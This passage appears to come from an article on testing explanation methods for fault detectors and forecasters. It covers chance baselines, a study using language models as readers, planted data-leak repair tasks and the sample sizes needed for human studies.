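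Some faults were much easier to locate than others. When several storage processes failed at once, the labels flagged 140 measurements on average, so a random guess would be right 82% of the time. When a single disk failed, the labels flagged only four, which reduced that chance to about 2%. A practical test should therefore compare each result with chance for that type of fault. The labels also leave out knock-on disturbances, so these rankings could describe the detectors correctly and still be of little use to an engineer.

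The same study includes a rough test of whether a correct explanation helps its reader, using five language models in place of engineers. The models received a summary or picture of the measurements and had to identify an affected measurement and the fault's time, type and severity. Without help, they named an affected measurement in only 1% to 2% of cases on average. When Stanzione and colleagues told them which components the fault had affected, as a perfect explanation would, accuracy on the time of the fault rose by 14.4 percentage points and the score for its type by 4.7, while the score for severity hardly changed. Even a perfect explanation helped these models only a little, so a poor result in a practical test may be due to the reader rather than the method.

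Failure prediction suits networks with a known mechanism. For example, a forecaster that copies the value from 24 hours earlier works on a machine with a 12-hour cycle, because 24 hours is two full cycles. On a machine with a 16-hour cycle, it is off by half a cycle and predicts troughs where there should be peaks. Someone who has read a correct explanation of the forecaster should be able to predict which machine it will fail on without seeing any forecasts.

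For a repair test, the suite could plant a fault in the training data. For example, one channel might contain the next day's demand during training but only noise in real use. A participant would use the explanation to find that channel, remove it and retrain the forecaster. The score would be the fall in forecast error on data without the leak. Because this score depends on what the model learned, a plausible explanation of electricity demand would not be enough.

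These tests need at least three groups of participants: one with the real explanation, one with none and one with an explanation of a different model. The third group shows whether people do better just because they have something to read. Such studies are expensive. If 50% of people find a fault without help and 65% find it with an explanation, an experiment needs about 170 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need fewer people if each one examined many models or if language models took their place, although results from language models might not apply to people.

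Methods can also be narrowly optimised for practical tests. If every planted fault is a leaking channel, a method can succeed by naming the channel that best predicts the target in the training data, without examining the model. The suite therefore needs to vary the faults, and it should include this rule among the adversarial entries.
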